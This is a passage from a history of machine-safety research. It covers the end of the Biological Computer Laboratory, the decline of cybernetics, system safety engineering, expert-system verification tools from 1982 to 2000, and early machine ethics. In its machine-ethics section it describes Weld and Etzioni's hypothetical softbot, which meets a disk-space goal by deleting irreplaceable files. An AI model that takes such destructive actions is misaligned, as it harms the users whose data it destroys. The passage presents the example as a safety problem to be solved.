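Published closing dates for the Biological Computer Laboratory range from 1970 to 1976. Malapi-Nelson gives 1970, which cannot be right, because the Air Force was still paying for research there in 1972. Hutchinson's *"Nerve center" of the cybernetic world* gives 1975, and the University of Illinois Distributed Museum's *Heinz von Foerster* gives 1976. The university archive's description of von Foerster's papers, in the University of Illinois Library's *The Cybernetics Thought Collective (Digital Surrogates)*, lists him as director from 1958 to 1974.

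Most of the disagreement over the dates disappears if von Foerster's retirement and the laboratory's winding up are treated as separate events. The last grant ended on 31 August 1974 and von Foerster retired that autumn, so the laboratory ended that year as a research programme with money and a director. He still had 12 graduate students to supervise, and the department gave him an office for that purpose. The laboratory had wound up completely about two years later. Umpleby dates the retirement to 1976, and Müller says in one place that von Foerster retired at 65, an age he reached only that year. Letters from the time contradict both, since his wife was already writing about his retirement in October 1974. Open Humanities Press' *Of Phantom Limbs and Foreign Bodies* (2013) describes him as facing retirement in the summer of 1975, months after he had retired.

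### Seven explanations

Writers on the decline of cybernetics often conflate the breakup of the Macy group with the closing of the laboratory two decades later. Most of the proposed causes could have contributed to only one of these events.

| Explanation | When it applied | Breakup of the Macy group, 1951–53 | Laboratory's loss of grants, 1968–72 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI drew the money away | From the late 1950s | Too late | Possible, clearest in 1972 |
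| Mansfield Amendment | From November 1969 | Too late | Contributed, but most grants had already ended |
| No agreed fundamentals | From 1946 | Possible | Does not explain the timing |
| Hostile departments | Open conflict from the late 1960s | Little evidence | Left nothing to fall back on |
| No degree programmes | Throughout | Little evidence | Explains the lack of a successor |
| Personal quarrels | 1951 | Contributed | Too early |
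| Conceptual failure | About 1946 to 1955 | Possible | Too early |

Malapi-Nelson makes the fullest case against blaming the end of cybernetics on a loss of funding. Minsky and Papert's 1969 book showed the limits of the perceptron, a simple artificial neural network, and the usual account is that military funders then moved their money to symbolic AI and left cybernetics with nothing. Malapi-Nelson objects that neural networks were only one part of cybernetics, and that von Neumann had criticised them from inside the group in the 1940s without ending it. The original movement was also effectively over by 1954, he argues, so a 1969 book cannot have ended it. He does not count the laboratory's later struggle for grants as part of that movement's decline, because by then the laboratory had turned to different work, "second-order" cybernetics, which treats the observer as part of the system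 under study.

The chronological objection is convincing for the Macy group. The Ratio Club, a British dining club of cyberneticians, also supports it, because its members pursued the subject largely in their free time and had no government grants to lose. The club met four times in 1953, three times in 1954, twice in 1955 and only once after that. But Malapi-Nelson's treatment of the laboratory nearly settles the matter by definition. Ashby worked at the laboratory until 1972, and for most of the 1960s its members were still building machines to test cybernetic ideas. Von Foerster's interest in the observer became dominant only towards the end.

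Asaro suggests a better account of AI's influence. By the mid to late 1960s, digital simulations were taking over the conferences where the laboratory had made its name. Researchers could copy a program onto tape and run it on a similar computer elsewhere, whereas rebuilding one of the laboratory's machines took months and two copies might behave differently. This made it far easier for others to build on the results of a simulation. The timing of this shift fits the years in which the grants ran out, though no funder is on record as giving it as a reason.

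Malapi-Nelson favours a conceptual explanation for the collapse of cybernetics. Cyberneticians claimed to understand living things by building machines that behaved like them, and in his account the two people who took this approach furthest both abandoned it. Ashby's homeostat worked with a few variables. He then built a larger machine, watched it behave chaotically for two years and turned to abstract theory. Von Neumann argued that an accurate network model of the brain would be too complex for anyone to use, and proposed building a machine that could reproduce itself. Friction, weight and heat made this impractical, so he too turned to mathematics. These difficulties were real and arose at about the time of the supposed collapse, but Malapi-Nelson does not show that they caused members to leave or funders to withdraw. The machines at Illinois were also built after the supposed collapse.

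Umpleby puts more weight on the lack of agreed fundamentals. He follows a dissertation by Eric Dent, who identified eight new concerns of the systems sciences after the war, including self-organisation and the role of the observer. Each subfield chose a different combination and developed its own language and methods. But the subfields were as divided in 1960, when money was plentiful, as in 1970. The main effect of this division was probably indirect, since it is hard to design a degree course when the teachers disagree about what the subject is.

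Relations with the university also worsened. In 1969 students on a course run by the laboratory produced *The Whole University Catalogue*, which listed drugs and sex among its contributors' interests. Parents' groups protested, and von Foerster had to defend himself at a hearing. The hostility had limits, though, because the head of department put his name to the large 1972 application. The quarrel of 1951 cannot explain much at Illinois either, because the laboratory opened seven years later with help from people on both sides of it.

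Müller attributes the decline solely to a lack of funding, which is roughly right about the laboratory if "funding" includes its reliance on a few officials in one office. But many university groups survive the loss of a grant because the university needs somebody to teach their subject. Umpleby observes that the few American degree programmes in cybernetics usually closed when their founders retired or died. At Illinois, no course of study required a successor to von Foerster, and the university did not appoint one.

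### Where the ideas went

Umpleby divides what survived of cybernetics into four traditions. The work of Alan Turing and von Neumann became computer science, AI and robotics. Wiener's work became part of electrical engineering, where engineers use feedback in systems from thermostats to automated assembly lines. McCulloch's interest in the brain led to second-order cybernetics, which the American Society for Cybernetics continued. The anthropologists Gregory Bateson and Margaret Mead brought the ideas into the social sciences and family therapy.

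Control engineering is a clear example of a field that absorbed ideas from cybernetics. It has its own departments and professional societies, and its students learn to choose the equivalent of *k* without calling themselves cyberneticians. After von Foerster moved to California, family therapists and management consultants took up his ideas, and the German sociologist Niklas Luhmann later used them in his work.

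Research on complex systems is harder to classify. Umpleby regards the conferences on self-organising systems as its forerunner, and says that the Santa Fe Institute, its best-known centre, developed simulation methods from ideas about self-organisation and cellular automata. But he complains that writers in the field rarely refer to cybernetics, and attributes this to the lack of degree programmes, without which people reinvent ideas. Some of the field's methods can therefore be traced to earlier work, though much of the rest may have been rediscovered.

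### System safety engineering

The line of research closest to Wiener's worry includes Ashby's law of requisite variety, which he published in 1956. The law implies that a controller with too few responses will fail against some disturbances, however well it chooses among them. Suppose a plant can suffer 12 different disturbances, its operator has three possible responses, and under any one response, different disturbances lead to different outcomes. Each response can then produce a given outcome for at most one disturbance, so three responses can bring at most three disturbances to the same outcome. The 12 disturbances must therefore produce at least 12 ÷ 3 = 4 outcomes. If only one outcome is safe, the operator needs at least 12 responses to keep the plant safe under every disturbance.

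Jens Rasmussen, a Danish engineer who studied nuclear plants and other hazardous industries, brought this way of thinking into safety research. In 1992 he and Kim Vicente cited Ashby's law in their work on control-room displays. In 1997 Rasmussen argued that people under pressure to save money and effort drift towards the limits of safe operation, so safety is a control problem at every level, from the operator to the regulator.

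Nancy Leveson of MIT developed the idea into an accident model called STAMP, in a 2004 article and the book *Engineering a Safer World* (2011). Older methods mostly look for a chain of component failures. In Leveson's model, an accident happens when the controls on a system fail to keep it within safety constraints, which can occur even if every part works. She takes from Ashby the requirement that a controller have a goal, a model of the process, and ways to observe its state and act on it. Analysts then ask how each control action could cause harm if it is missing, given when it should not be, mistimed, stopped too soon or continued too long.

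One of her examples is the Mars Polar Lander, which NASA lost in 1999. The most likely explanation is that the legs jolted as they unfolded, the sensors registered this as a touchdown, and the software shut off the engines while the craft was still about 40 metres up. The sensors and software behaved as specified. The failure resembles Wiener's monkey's paw, since the machine carried out an instruction that did not match what people wanted.

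Leveson traces concepts in her field to both Wiener and Ashby, but the field did not continue a cybernetic safety programme, because there had been none. Engineers developed system safety separately, in American missile programmes in the 1950s and 1960s. Aerospace, nuclear power and other industries kept paying for it because accidents were expensive and regulators wanted evidence of safety. The method also covers only part of Wiener's problem. It relies on analysts who can name the hazards and write down the constraints, whereas he was most concerned about machines that learn habits their designers did not foresee.

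## Checking expert systems for errors, 1982 to 2000

Unlike Wiener's readers, researchers working on expert systems had machines in everyday use, built from rules that people could read and check. In the 1970s Stanford University's MYCIN diagnosed blood infections, and XCON later configured computer systems. A wrong rule in a medical system could lead a doctor to give the wrong drug. From 1982 a growing group of researchers looked for ways to find such errors before anyone relied on a system's advice.

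These researchers had a shared problem, methods that other groups could reuse, and regular meetings, so their work was clearly a research programme. It doesn't look like a movement in Frickel and Gross's sense, because there is no sign that anyone in AI resisted it.

Before 1982, developers mostly ran a system on sample cases and asked experts whether the answers were acceptable. In *Validation of Knowledge-Based Systems*, a survey of North American work from the mid-1990s, Preece reports that the first evaluations of XCON and MYCIN missed flaws that would make both systems fail in the field. XCON's test cases covered too few situations, and MYCIN's evaluators had not tried it under working conditions. Testing every path from question to answer was hardly possible. By one estimate MYCIN's rules allowed about 900, an expert would have had to judge the result of each, and a real case involved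 several at once.

### How a rule-based system reasons

Suppose a system contains two rules: every professor has a PhD, and everyone with a PhD is a graduate. A user enters the fact that Ann is a professor. The inference engine, the part of the program that applies the rules, looks for a rule whose conditions match the known facts. It finds the rule about professors and adds the fact that Ann has a PhD. That fact matches the other rule, so the engine adds that Ann is a graduate. It then stops, because no rule adds anything more. Some engines instead work backwards from the question of whether Ann is a graduate. They find a rule that would establish it and check whether that rule's conditions hold.

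The rules make up the knowledge base. Batarseh (2011) points out in *Incremental Lifecycle Validation Of Knowledge-based Systems Through Commonkads* that developers mainly need to check the knowledge base, because they usually buy the inference engine ready-made. Each rule is easy to read by itself, but problems arise from combinations of rules, especially when several people have added rules over several years.

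Researchers divided the checking into two tasks. Verification means checking for formal defects, such as contradictions, usually without running the system. Validation means judging whether the system performs acceptably for its purpose. Most of the research after 1982 was on verification. Preece thinks this is partly because university computer science departments did most of the work, and formal methods were a more common research topic there than experiments.

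### Four anomalies

Preece describes four patterns that suggest something is wrong with a set of rules. The table puts his small examples partly into words. An arrow means "implies".

| Anomaly | Rules | What looks wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Redundancy | professor → has a PhD; has a PhD → graduate; professor → graduate | The other two rules already lead from "professor" to "graduate" |
| Ambivalence | teaching assistant → staff; teaching assistant and enrolled → student | An enrolled teaching assistant is both staff and student, a combination that the experts have ruled out |
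| Circularity | has a degree → graduate; graduate → has a degree | The engine could go round in a loop |
| Deficiency | P → R; not P, and Q → not R | If P and Q are both false, the system concludes nothing about R |

The exact definitions refer to permissible inputs, meaning combinations of facts that could occur in the real world. A rule is redundant if, for every permissible input, the system reaches the same final conclusions with or without it. A knowledge base is ambivalent if some permissible input leads to a combination of conclusions the experts have declared impossible. It is circular if some of its rules can form a loop, and deficient if some permissible input fails to produce a conclusion it should.

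A program can find redundant rules and loops by examining the rules alone. To find ambivalence beyond plain contradictions, it also needs a list of forbidden combinations, which may be wrong. For example, the list might forbid being both staff and student, but at many universities a teaching assistant is both. The designer should then correct the list rather than the rules.

Deficiency is the hardest to detect, because a program can't determine which conclusions ought to follow. A tool called COVER looked for gaps only among inputs that existing rules connected, since trying every combination would have taken too long and produced many meaningless warnings. If no rule in a medical system connected pregnancy with a certain drug, COVER might not report that the system lacked a warning about taking that drug during pregnancy. Preece regards this as a basic limit of all such programs, because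 they can inspect the rules but have no information about the world outside them.

### KB-Reducer's labels

Contradictions and redundancies are harder to spot when they depend on long chains of rules. In 1987 Allen Ginsberg of AT&T Bell Laboratories developed KB-Reducer to find them. For each conclusion, the program computes a label, which lists the smallest sets of inputs that lead to that conclusion. It starts with rules that depend only on inputs, then moves on to rules that depend on the conclusions of earlier rules.

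Take the rules p → q, q → r and p → r, with p as the only input.

1. The rule p → q depends only on an input. It gives q the label {p}.
2. The rule p → r also depends only on an input. It gives r the label {p}.
3. The rule q → r depends on q, whose label is {p}. It therefore offers another way from p to r, and the label of r remains {p}.
4. The program now checks which rules are the only source of an entry in some label. Only p → q supplies the entry for q, so the program keeps it. Both q → r and p → r supply the entry for r, so the program reports both as redundant.

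The designer can safely delete either of the reported rules, but deleting both would leave no way to reach r. The choice may also matter if somebody later adds a new input, s, and the rule s → q. The label of q would then be {p} or {s}, and s could lead to r only through q → r. If the designer had already deleted q → r, which was correctly reported as redundant at the time, the system would fail to conclude r from s.

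An anomaly is therefore only a reason to look more closely. Another reason many anomalies turn out to be harmless, according to Preece, is that few real expert systems are purely logical. In many, the engine chooses one rule at a time, and applying that rule changes the stored facts, so another rule may no longer match them. Two rules that contradict each other as written may then never both take effect.

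KB-Reducer also used labels to find contradictions. In the teaching assistant example, the label of "staff" was {teaching assistant} and the label of "student" was {teaching assistant, enrolled}. Every input that satisfied the longer label also satisfied the shorter one, so the program reported a contradiction. If neither label contained the other, it reported a possible contradiction, unless the designer had declared that the two could not be satisfied together.

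In theory the method could take impossibly long. Each input can be true, false or unspecified, so *n* inputs allow 3ⁿ combinations, or about 847 billion for 25 inputs. Ginsberg argued that this would rarely happen, because nobody writes rules that distinguish so many cases. In practice KB-Reducer checked a knowledge base of 570 rules in ten hours of computing time, generating 35,000 sets of inputs. Ginsberg later published a corrected version of its test for redundancy, because the original could give different answers depending on the order in which it computed the labels.

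### From the ONCOCIN checker to COVER

The research began with ONCOCIN, a Stanford system that advised doctors on drug and radiation treatment for cancer patients. In 1982 the Stanford group wrote a Rule Checking Program for it, which Preece says people generally regard as the first verification tool for an expert system. The program looked for redundant, conflicting and missing rules. Because this required no medical knowledge, other groups could apply the same idea to rules about telephone networks or aircraft.

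Lockheed's EVA project, which ran from 1986 to 1993, was the most ambitious. It was meant to check any expert system written in any language. The developers translated rules into formal logic and used a theorem prover, a program that searches for proofs. To test a rule for redundancy, EVA removed it, assumed that its conditions held, and tried to prove its conclusion from the other rules. Users could also supply facts about the meaning of terms. Without them, EVA could detect that somebody was both male and not male, but it could detect that somebody was both male and pregnant only if a user had specified that males cannot be pregnant. EVA worked for several popular languages, but only for the parts that translated into logic. Preece considered the general problem still unsolved.

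By the time of Preece's survey, Lockheed had stopped developing EVA and nobody was using it. Preece wrote that one of the main reasons was that its Prolog software was hard to move to other computers. An outside company was considering rewriting it in the language C. Portability was a real obstacle, but the disuse also suggests weak demand, since a company that badly needed the checks would probably have paid for the rewrite.

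AT&T never used KB-Reducer in its operations, but Boeing did, after helping to extend it to a richer logic in 1990 and producing a version that handled equations in 1992. COVER started in Britain with a medical application, and Preece developed it further at Concordia University in Montréal, with a research contract from Bell Canada. It first ran the checks that needed the least computation, so that users could correct simple mistakes before those mistakes produced dozens of confusing reports about chains of rules.

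Researchers also tried to verify systems whose rules behave more like steps in an ordinary program. They adapted methods for proving programs correct, and these could show, for example, that a system would never reach a forbidden state. But apart from one IBM project, they had applied the methods only to toy problems such as noughts and crosses or packing groceries, and even these took a lot of effort.

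### Faults in working systems

By the mid-1990s Boeing had used the checking tool KB-Reducer on seven of its own expert systems and found a variety of faults. The tool still took a lot of computing time, but none of the seven systems came close to the worst case. Another tool, COVER, found faults in systems from Bell Canada, NASA, 3M and the British health services.

In the COVER trials, the simplest checks found the highest percentage of faults. These integrity checks detect problems such as a condition that can never be true because no user can enter the required value and no other rule produces it. Their running time grows in proportion to the number of rules. Comparing every pair of rules takes much longer, since 500 rules form 124,750 pairs, and checking whole chains can take longer still. The result was better for people who wanted to use the method than for the research programme.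 If quick checks find most of the faults, the makers of expert-system software can build them in, and specialists in verification have less to offer.

The evidence is encouraging but limited. Preece was reporting partly on a tool he had developed, and a fault in a rule base may never have led to bad advice. Finding faults in a handful of systems doesn't show how many the tools missed.

An experiment with ONCOCIN addressed this last question by planting errors. An expert suggested ten likely mistakes, the researchers put them into the knowledge base, and a program called ScriptGen generated realistic patient histories to expose them. It detected five. ScriptGen couldn't detect redundancy, and redundant rules could keep it from detecting other errors, so it worked best after an anomaly checker. The number of cases to test was also a problem, because the minimum number of paths through ONCOCIN's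 rules rose from 30 to 8,163 as the subset under study grew from 4 rules to 29.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Electric Power Research Institute paid the contractor SAIC to assess whether 134 techniques for validating conventional software would also work for expert systems, or whether special methods were needed. SAIC also ran an experiment comparing verification tools for expert systems. The regulator's involvement was the closest that the American work came to outside demand, since a regulator that must judge a nuclear plant's software has a practical need for such answers. But commissioning a study didn't by itself oblige the owners of expert systems to check them.

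### What a system must never do

Much of this research was about quality in general, but some was explicitly about safety. In a 1988 report that Preece calls influential, John Rushby separated an expert system's ordinary requirements, such as speed and input format, from requirements about its competence. He also distinguished the competence users would like from the minimum they must have. It may be impossible to specify the best diagnosis for every case, but feasible to specify what the system must never recommend. Developers could then check the minimum requirements thoroughly even if the other competence requirements remained vague.

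Lance Miller put the same priority into practice with "heuristic testing". He assumed that some errors would always remain in a complex system, so he wanted testers to look for the most harmful ones first. They would ask experts which actions could hurt somebody and then test the rules that led to those actions. One such action was opening a spacecraft's airlock without knowing that everyone inside was wearing a spacesuit. Rushby and Miller asked for something more modest than Wiener, who had wanted people to be sure of the purpose they put into a machine. Engineers could test for what Rushby and Miller asked, but they too relied on somebody being able to name the dangers in advance.

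### Meetings and the Safe-KBS project

Researchers who studied how to check expert systems for errors had somewhere to present their work in most years of the 1990s. The American Association for Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) held workshops from 1988 to 1992, according to O'Leary's *Verification and validation of intelligent systems*. The international AI conferences of 1989, 1991 and 1993 also had workshops, and researchers met at NASA in Houston in 1992 and at an IEEE conference in Orlando in 1993. The main European series, EUROVAV, met in Cambridge in 1991, Palma de Mallorca in 1993, Chambéry in 1995, Leuven in 1997 and Oslo in 1999.

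The European Community also paid for several projects. The last that EUROVAV featured was Safe-KBS, which a group including Italian and Norwegian organisations completed in 1998. It aimed to define how to build and certify expert systems for safety-critical uses, especially systems embedded in larger machines. The group produced a development procedure that covered a system's whole life and allowed for formal methods and certification, along with a catalogue of design solutions meant to make such systems easier to trust. Giovanna Dondossola, who worked on the formal methods, concluded that no single formal method suited every kind of expert system.

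One of the partners was Det Norske Veritas (DNV), a Norwegian organisation that inspects and certifies ships. It had a possible way to turn research into steady income. *The 5th European Symposium on Validation and Verification of Knowledge Based Systems* (Coenen, 1999) reports that DNV's Per Martinsen told the Oslo meeting that certification had cut insurance premiums by 75%. But his colleague Anca Vermesan pointed out that shipowners themselves had wanted certification, and she was not convinced that software owners did. The report mentions no law that would have forced software owners to have their software certified, like the laws that now require audits of some AI developers.

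The Oslo symposium had 30 participants from ten countries. Coenen describes about 25 talks, so nearly everyone must have come to speak. Such a meeting can keep specialists in touch, but it is a poor place to recruit new ones because almost no potential recruits attend.

### After 1999

The organisers of the EUROVAV symposium in Oslo expected the series to continue. Most delegates seemed to favour Germany for 2001, and Poland was to follow in 2003. Coenen, Bench-Capon and colleagues (2000) still announced in *Validation and verification of knowledge-based systems* that plans for 2001 were under way. However, dblp, a large database of computer science publications, lists no proceedings after Oslo on its page *European Symposium on Validation and Verification of Knowledge Based Systems (EUROVAV)*. A small meeting may have taken place without published proceedings, but the series seems to have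 ended as a regular outlet for research after Oslo.

Individual researchers carried on. In *Towards Reducing Human Involvement in Validation of Knowledge-Based Systems*, Knauf, Tsuruta and Gonzalez (2005) were still working on an old difficulty, that human experts have to judge test results. Avelino Gonzalez, of the University of Central Florida, also supervised Batarseh's 2011 dissertation. Batarseh built a new validation method and compared it with others, including VIVA, which came from a European project of the early 1990s. He found that companies mostly relied on manual reviews to verify their systems. After almost thirty years of research on checking, CommonKADS, which he describes as the de facto standard for building knowledge-based systems, still did not define verification, validation or testing in any of its models.

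In *Validation of knowledge-based systems*, a reassessment of the whole field, Batarseh and Gonzalez (2015) wrote that research and development had "reduced drastically" and that the subject had lost importance over the previous decade. Their reference list suggests a gradual decline. It contains about as many works on the subject from 2000 or later as from before, but nearly half of the later ones date from 2000 to 2002. Authors choose references for many reasons, so this is weak evidence of how much research was done overall. The problem remained, since studies indicated that the industry still lacked rigorous validation methods. By the definition used here, the programme had largely lapsed, though a few researchers were still active.

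The main reason the abstract gives for the decline is persistent software problems and failures. On its own, this explanation is puzzling, because failures in aircraft and power stations have usually increased the demand for safety work, and Batarseh and Gonzalez say that most researchers saw rigorous checking as the only way to eliminate the problems. Failures might have discouraged companies from building expert systems, which would have left less to check, or convinced funders that the checking methods didn't work. Either is possible, but each depends on other causes, such as the state of the expert-systems business or the record of the tools.

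### The AI funding collapse

In the early 1980s companies and governments spent heavily on expert systems. In 1983 DARPA, the US defence research agency, began Strategic Computing, a programme to develop military uses of AI, and spent about a billion dollars on it over ten years. The boom began to collapse in 1987. Ordinary workstations had become good enough to run AI programs, so the market for computers built for the AI language Lisp disappeared. Many companies also found large rule bases expensive to maintain. DARPA cut its spending on AI in the late 1980s and ended Strategic Computing in 1993. AI researchers came to call this period an "AI winter".

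The collapse cannot directly explain what happened in 1999, because most of the programme's meetings began after it. The first AAAI workshop took place in 1988 and the first EUROVAV in 1991. Research on checking could grow for a time while the industry shrank, probably because companies still had to maintain the expert systems they had put into use. Grants and contracts already agreed would also have delayed the effect.

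The timing fits the American tools much better. Development ended on COVER in 1992 and on EVA and KB-Reducer in 1993. At least one of these projects depended partly on DARPA, which had paid for an offshoot of EVA that ran the checks more efficiently. It is therefore reasonable to separate the North American decline from the European one. Companies in North America stopped building new tools in the early 1990s, as enthusiasm for expert systems faded, while European researchers continued for several more years with public money.

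That money also became scarce at the end of the decade. Safe-KBS finished in 1998. One of its partners, DNV, sponsored the Oslo meeting and provided one of the meeting's two chairs. The symposium may have lacked a similar sponsor for 2001, which would explain why the series stopped abruptly despite plans for two more meetings, but no organiser is on record as saying so.

### Missing requirements and few trials

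Checking whether a program does what it should requires a written statement of what it should do. Developers of expert systems often had no such document, because they built the system by interviewing a specialist and adding rules until the answers looked right. Preece calls the lack of formal requirements a serious difficulty for methods that try to prove a system correct. Anomaly detection was popular partly because it avoided this difficulty by looking for faults such as contradictions, which are suspicious whatever the rules are for.

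Without requirements to check a system against, anomaly detection couldn't establish very much. A medical system could be free of all four anomalies even if every rule recommended ten times the correct dose. A regulator or insurer would want to know whether the doses were right. The lack of requirements helps to explain why the researchers never had a product that an outside body could insist on. It doesn't explain why the programme declined when it did, because requirements had been lacking from the beginning.

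They also had few results from systems in real use. Preece found that the test-case generators developers had used in practice were each specific to one system, as ScriptGen was to ONCOCIN, and he found no evidence that anyone had used the general-purpose ones. He saw a promising trend towards comparing techniques by experiment, and hoped that more such studies would show how powerful each technique was.

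In Oslo in 1999, some speakers described practical applications, including a system that helped Portuguese power operators analyse faults and restore supply. DNV's Frode Høgberg planted faults in a sample system to see which ordinary software tests would find them, as the ONCOCIN researchers had done ten years earlier, but Vermesan explained that his framework gave only qualitative results. The field therefore only partly met the condition that results accumulate. Researchers built on one another's algorithms, and COVER could do things that the 1982 checker couldn't. But a company deciding whether to buy a tool in 1999 had little more evidence about how many serious errors it would prevent than it would have had in 1994.

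### A change in the technology

Anomaly checkers suited programs made up of separate logical rules. Many expert systems didn't fit this description well even in the 1980s, and developers moved further away from it in the 1990s. In a review discussing a 1994 workshop in Amsterdam, Preece described a field moving beyond "first generation" rule-based systems to more complicated designs. Developers increasingly combined rules with databases, neural networks and conventional code in a single program.

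Researchers tried to keep up with new kinds of system. AAAI's *Verification & Validation of Knowledge-Based Systems* (1997), the proceedings of another workshop, includes work on hybrid systems and systems of several interacting agents. In Oslo, Rik Gerrits, whose Dutch company was developing a verification tool for object-oriented expert systems, said that object-oriented design helped people build better systems more efficiently but made them harder to test. Each new kind of system needed new definitions of an anomaly and new algorithms, so researchers spent much of their effort adapting old checks. When AI research later turned to machine learning, there was almost nothing left for the method to check, because a neural network stores what it has learned in numbers and has no list of rules to compare.

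The delegates in Oslo disagreed about how to respond. Frans Coenen, who chaired the meeting with Vermesan, proposed that future symposia cover the checking of all AI systems. Most delegates supported him, but the broader symposia would have competed with established conferences on software testing, databases and AI. Gerrits wanted to limit the meeting to "true" knowledge-based systems, which would have made it dependent on a shrinking technology.

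The change in technology fits the timing of the later decline better than the funding collapse does. It also explains why the lack of a customer mattered so much. If a regulator or insurer had required checks, owners of old rule-based systems might have sustained a small checking business for years. Without such a requirement, researchers had little reason to stay with a technology that new students no longer wanted to study.

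### Databases, business rules and ordinary software

Coenen gave the Oslo delegates a more optimistic explanation of why the field had to change. He presumed that many techniques for checking rules had already moved from research into the mainstream, and he looked for new uses for them in databases. Databases have integrity constraints, which are conditions the stored data must satisfy. For example, no employee may have two dates of birth. These constraints resemble the forbidden combinations in Preece's example of ambivalence. Barry Eaglestone, a database researcher who spoke at the same meeting, worked on combining separate databases, where two organisations may use the same word for different things.

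Antoni Ligęza, from Cracow, gave a reason for moving towards databases: "people trust DB technology, they do not trust expert systems". He proposed describing data and rules in the same kind of table, so that engineers could analyse both with familiar methods. This was sensible, but it meant that the work would succeed as database research, with database journals and jobs, and would do little for a separate field of expert-system checking.

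The research also found a use in business rules, which companies still write to decide who qualifies for a loan or a discount, though they seldom call the resulting programs expert systems. In Oslo, Jan Vanthienen showed how to reorganise an expert system on Spanish social security law into a hierarchy of decision tables, which list each combination of conditions beside its outcome. In a well-made table, a missing combination appears as a blank row and a contradiction as a pair of overlapping rows, so people can find both easily. Software for business rules now commonly checks tables for these gaps and overlaps, which the research programme called deficiency and ambivalence. Vanthienen and Gerrits are at least two traceable links between that programme and commercial practice. It is harder to establish how much of present software descends from their work and how much its makers worked out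 for themselves.

Ordinary software assurance took over part of the validation work. A company that can test an expert system with the methods it uses for its other programs doesn't need a specialist community for that. The nuclear regulator's study of conventional techniques and Høgberg's experiments both suggested that such methods could be used. The *1998 European Workshop on Validation and Verification of Knowledge-Based Systems* (CEUR Workshop Proceedings, 1998), from a meeting near Trento between the last two symposia, contains a paper on checking clinical protocols, a subject that medical computing could support regardless of what happened to expert systems.

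Other fields therefore did absorb this work, but unevenly. Checks for contradictions, duplicates and gaps transferred easily because they took little effort, were precise, and were useful to people who had never heard of EUROVAV. Safe-KBS had aimed to certify that a machine's expert judgement was safe, which was harder to transfer because it needed customers who would ask for certificates. Vermesan had already doubted in 1999 that such customers existed.

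## Machine ethics

While European researchers were still holding workshops on checking expert systems, a few people set out to do something more ambitious and build artificial moral agents. Mitchell Waldrop had used the term "machine ethics" in a 1987 magazine article, according to *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents* (van Wynsberghe and Robbins, 2018). In 1994 Daniel Weld and Oren Etzioni, computer scientists at the University of Washington, showed how part of the idea might work in a program.

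### Planning without doing harm

In *The First Law of Robotics*, Weld and Etzioni (1994) predicted that society would reject autonomous agents unless researchers found "some credible means of making them safe". They took their title from Isaac Asimov's fictional rule that a robot may not injure a human being or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. In one of their examples, a "softbot" (software robot) is told to reduce disk use below 90%, and does so by deleting irreplaceable files that nobody had copied to tape. Wiener had described the same fault with his monkey's paw, but a programmer could try to fix it in a softbot.

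Their agent was a planner, a program that searches for a sequence of actions leading from a known starting state to a goal. They added two kinds of constraint. A *dont-disturb* constraint names a condition the agent must not make false at any point. A *restore* constraint names a condition the agent may make false along the way but should make true again by the end. For example, the agent may decompress a file to read it but should compress it again afterward.

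A plan satisfies dont-disturb(*C*) if every instance of *C* that is true at the start remains true after each action. It satisfies restore(*C*) if every such instance is true at the end, except where the goal requires the opposite. The agent therefore does not have to fix problems that already exist. If a constraint requires somebody's files to be private and one is already public, the agent can leave that file alone. These constraints can never contradict each other, because an agent that does nothing satisfies them all.

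A dont-disturb constraint outranks the user's order, and the order outranks a restore constraint. Suppose a dont-disturb constraint protects files that are not on tape, and the planner is considering deleting a paper to free some space. It has four options:

- **Disavow.** It can keep the action if the bad result was already true at the start. Here the file still exists, so this option fails.
- **Confront.** If the action does harm only under some condition, the planner can make sure that the condition does not hold. Deletion always removes the file, so this fails too.
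- **Evade.** It can satisfy the constraint in another way, by copying the file to tape.
- **Refuse.** It can reject the action and look for another way to free space.

If every plan breaks the constraint, the agent disobeys the order.

Checking each new action took little computing time, but only because Weld and Etzioni assumed a very simple world. The agent had complete and correct information, nothing else changed anything, and every action had a predictable result. They also left out most of the second half of Asimov's rule. An agent that tried to prevent all harm might spend all its time looking for dangers, and they guessed that users would find it extremely annoying. They had no efficient way to decide how much harm to accept in achieving a goal. Somebody also had to write the constraints, just as Leveson's analysts have to name the hazards. Weld and Etzioni cited her early work on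 software safety but left open how their own problem related to it.

Weld and Etzioni subtitled their article, *The First Law of Robotics*, "a call to arms", but few seem to have answered it. In *Machine Ethics*, the introduction to a 2019 journal issue, Winfield, Michael and colleagues trace the field to philosophical work published from 2000 onwards and do not mention Weld and Etzioni. A volume on multiagent systems did reprint their article (Weld and Etzioni, 2009), but it looks more like a precursor to the machine ethics programme than its start.

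### Which machines count as ethical

The philosopher James Moor gave the field its most widely used vocabulary in 2006. He explained it again for general readers three years later:

| Class | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical impact agent | Its actions have ethical consequences, intended or not | A watch that helps its owner keep appointments |
| Implicit ethical agent | Its designers have built in safeguards | A cash machine that checks the balance before paying out |
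| Explicit ethical agent | It processes ethical information and works out what to do, including when principles conflict | Asimov's fictional robots |
| Full ethical agent | It also has consciousness, intentionality and free will | A normal adult human |

In *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*, Moor recommended aiming for explicit ethical agents. Full ethical agents might never exist, and he thought that settling for implicit ones was "to be content with too little". He answered the objection that machines have no consciousness or free will by comparing them to chess programs, which have neither but play well because they receive the right information and process it well.

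The border between implicit and explicit agents is not very firm. Moor counts Asimov's robots as explicit because they consult their laws before acting. By that standard Weld and Etzioni's planner would also be explicit, although its constraints are safeguards of the kind Moor calls implicit. Winfield, in *How ethical is your ethical robot?*, says that the step from implicit to explicit agents is much bigger than the one before it, and that the gap between explicit and full agents is huge.

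Colin Allen, Iva Smit and Wendell Wallach treated machine ethics as an engineering problem. In *Artificial morality* (2005) they set out to design agents that act "as if" they were moral agents, which let them postpone the question of whether a machine could really be one. Wallach and Allen's book *Moral Machines* (2009) popularised their classification of methods. In a top-down approach, designers program the machine to follow a limited number of principles. In a bottom-up approach, the machine acquires its behaviour from cases or experience, without a theory stated in advance.

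Fixed instructions are not enough for a robot that can do many things. Yale Scientific gives the example of a care robot whose patient refuses medication. While the robot can do only a few things, its designers can foresee such situations and program a response to each. As it becomes able to do more, they can no longer predict every case, and the robot has to judge for itself.

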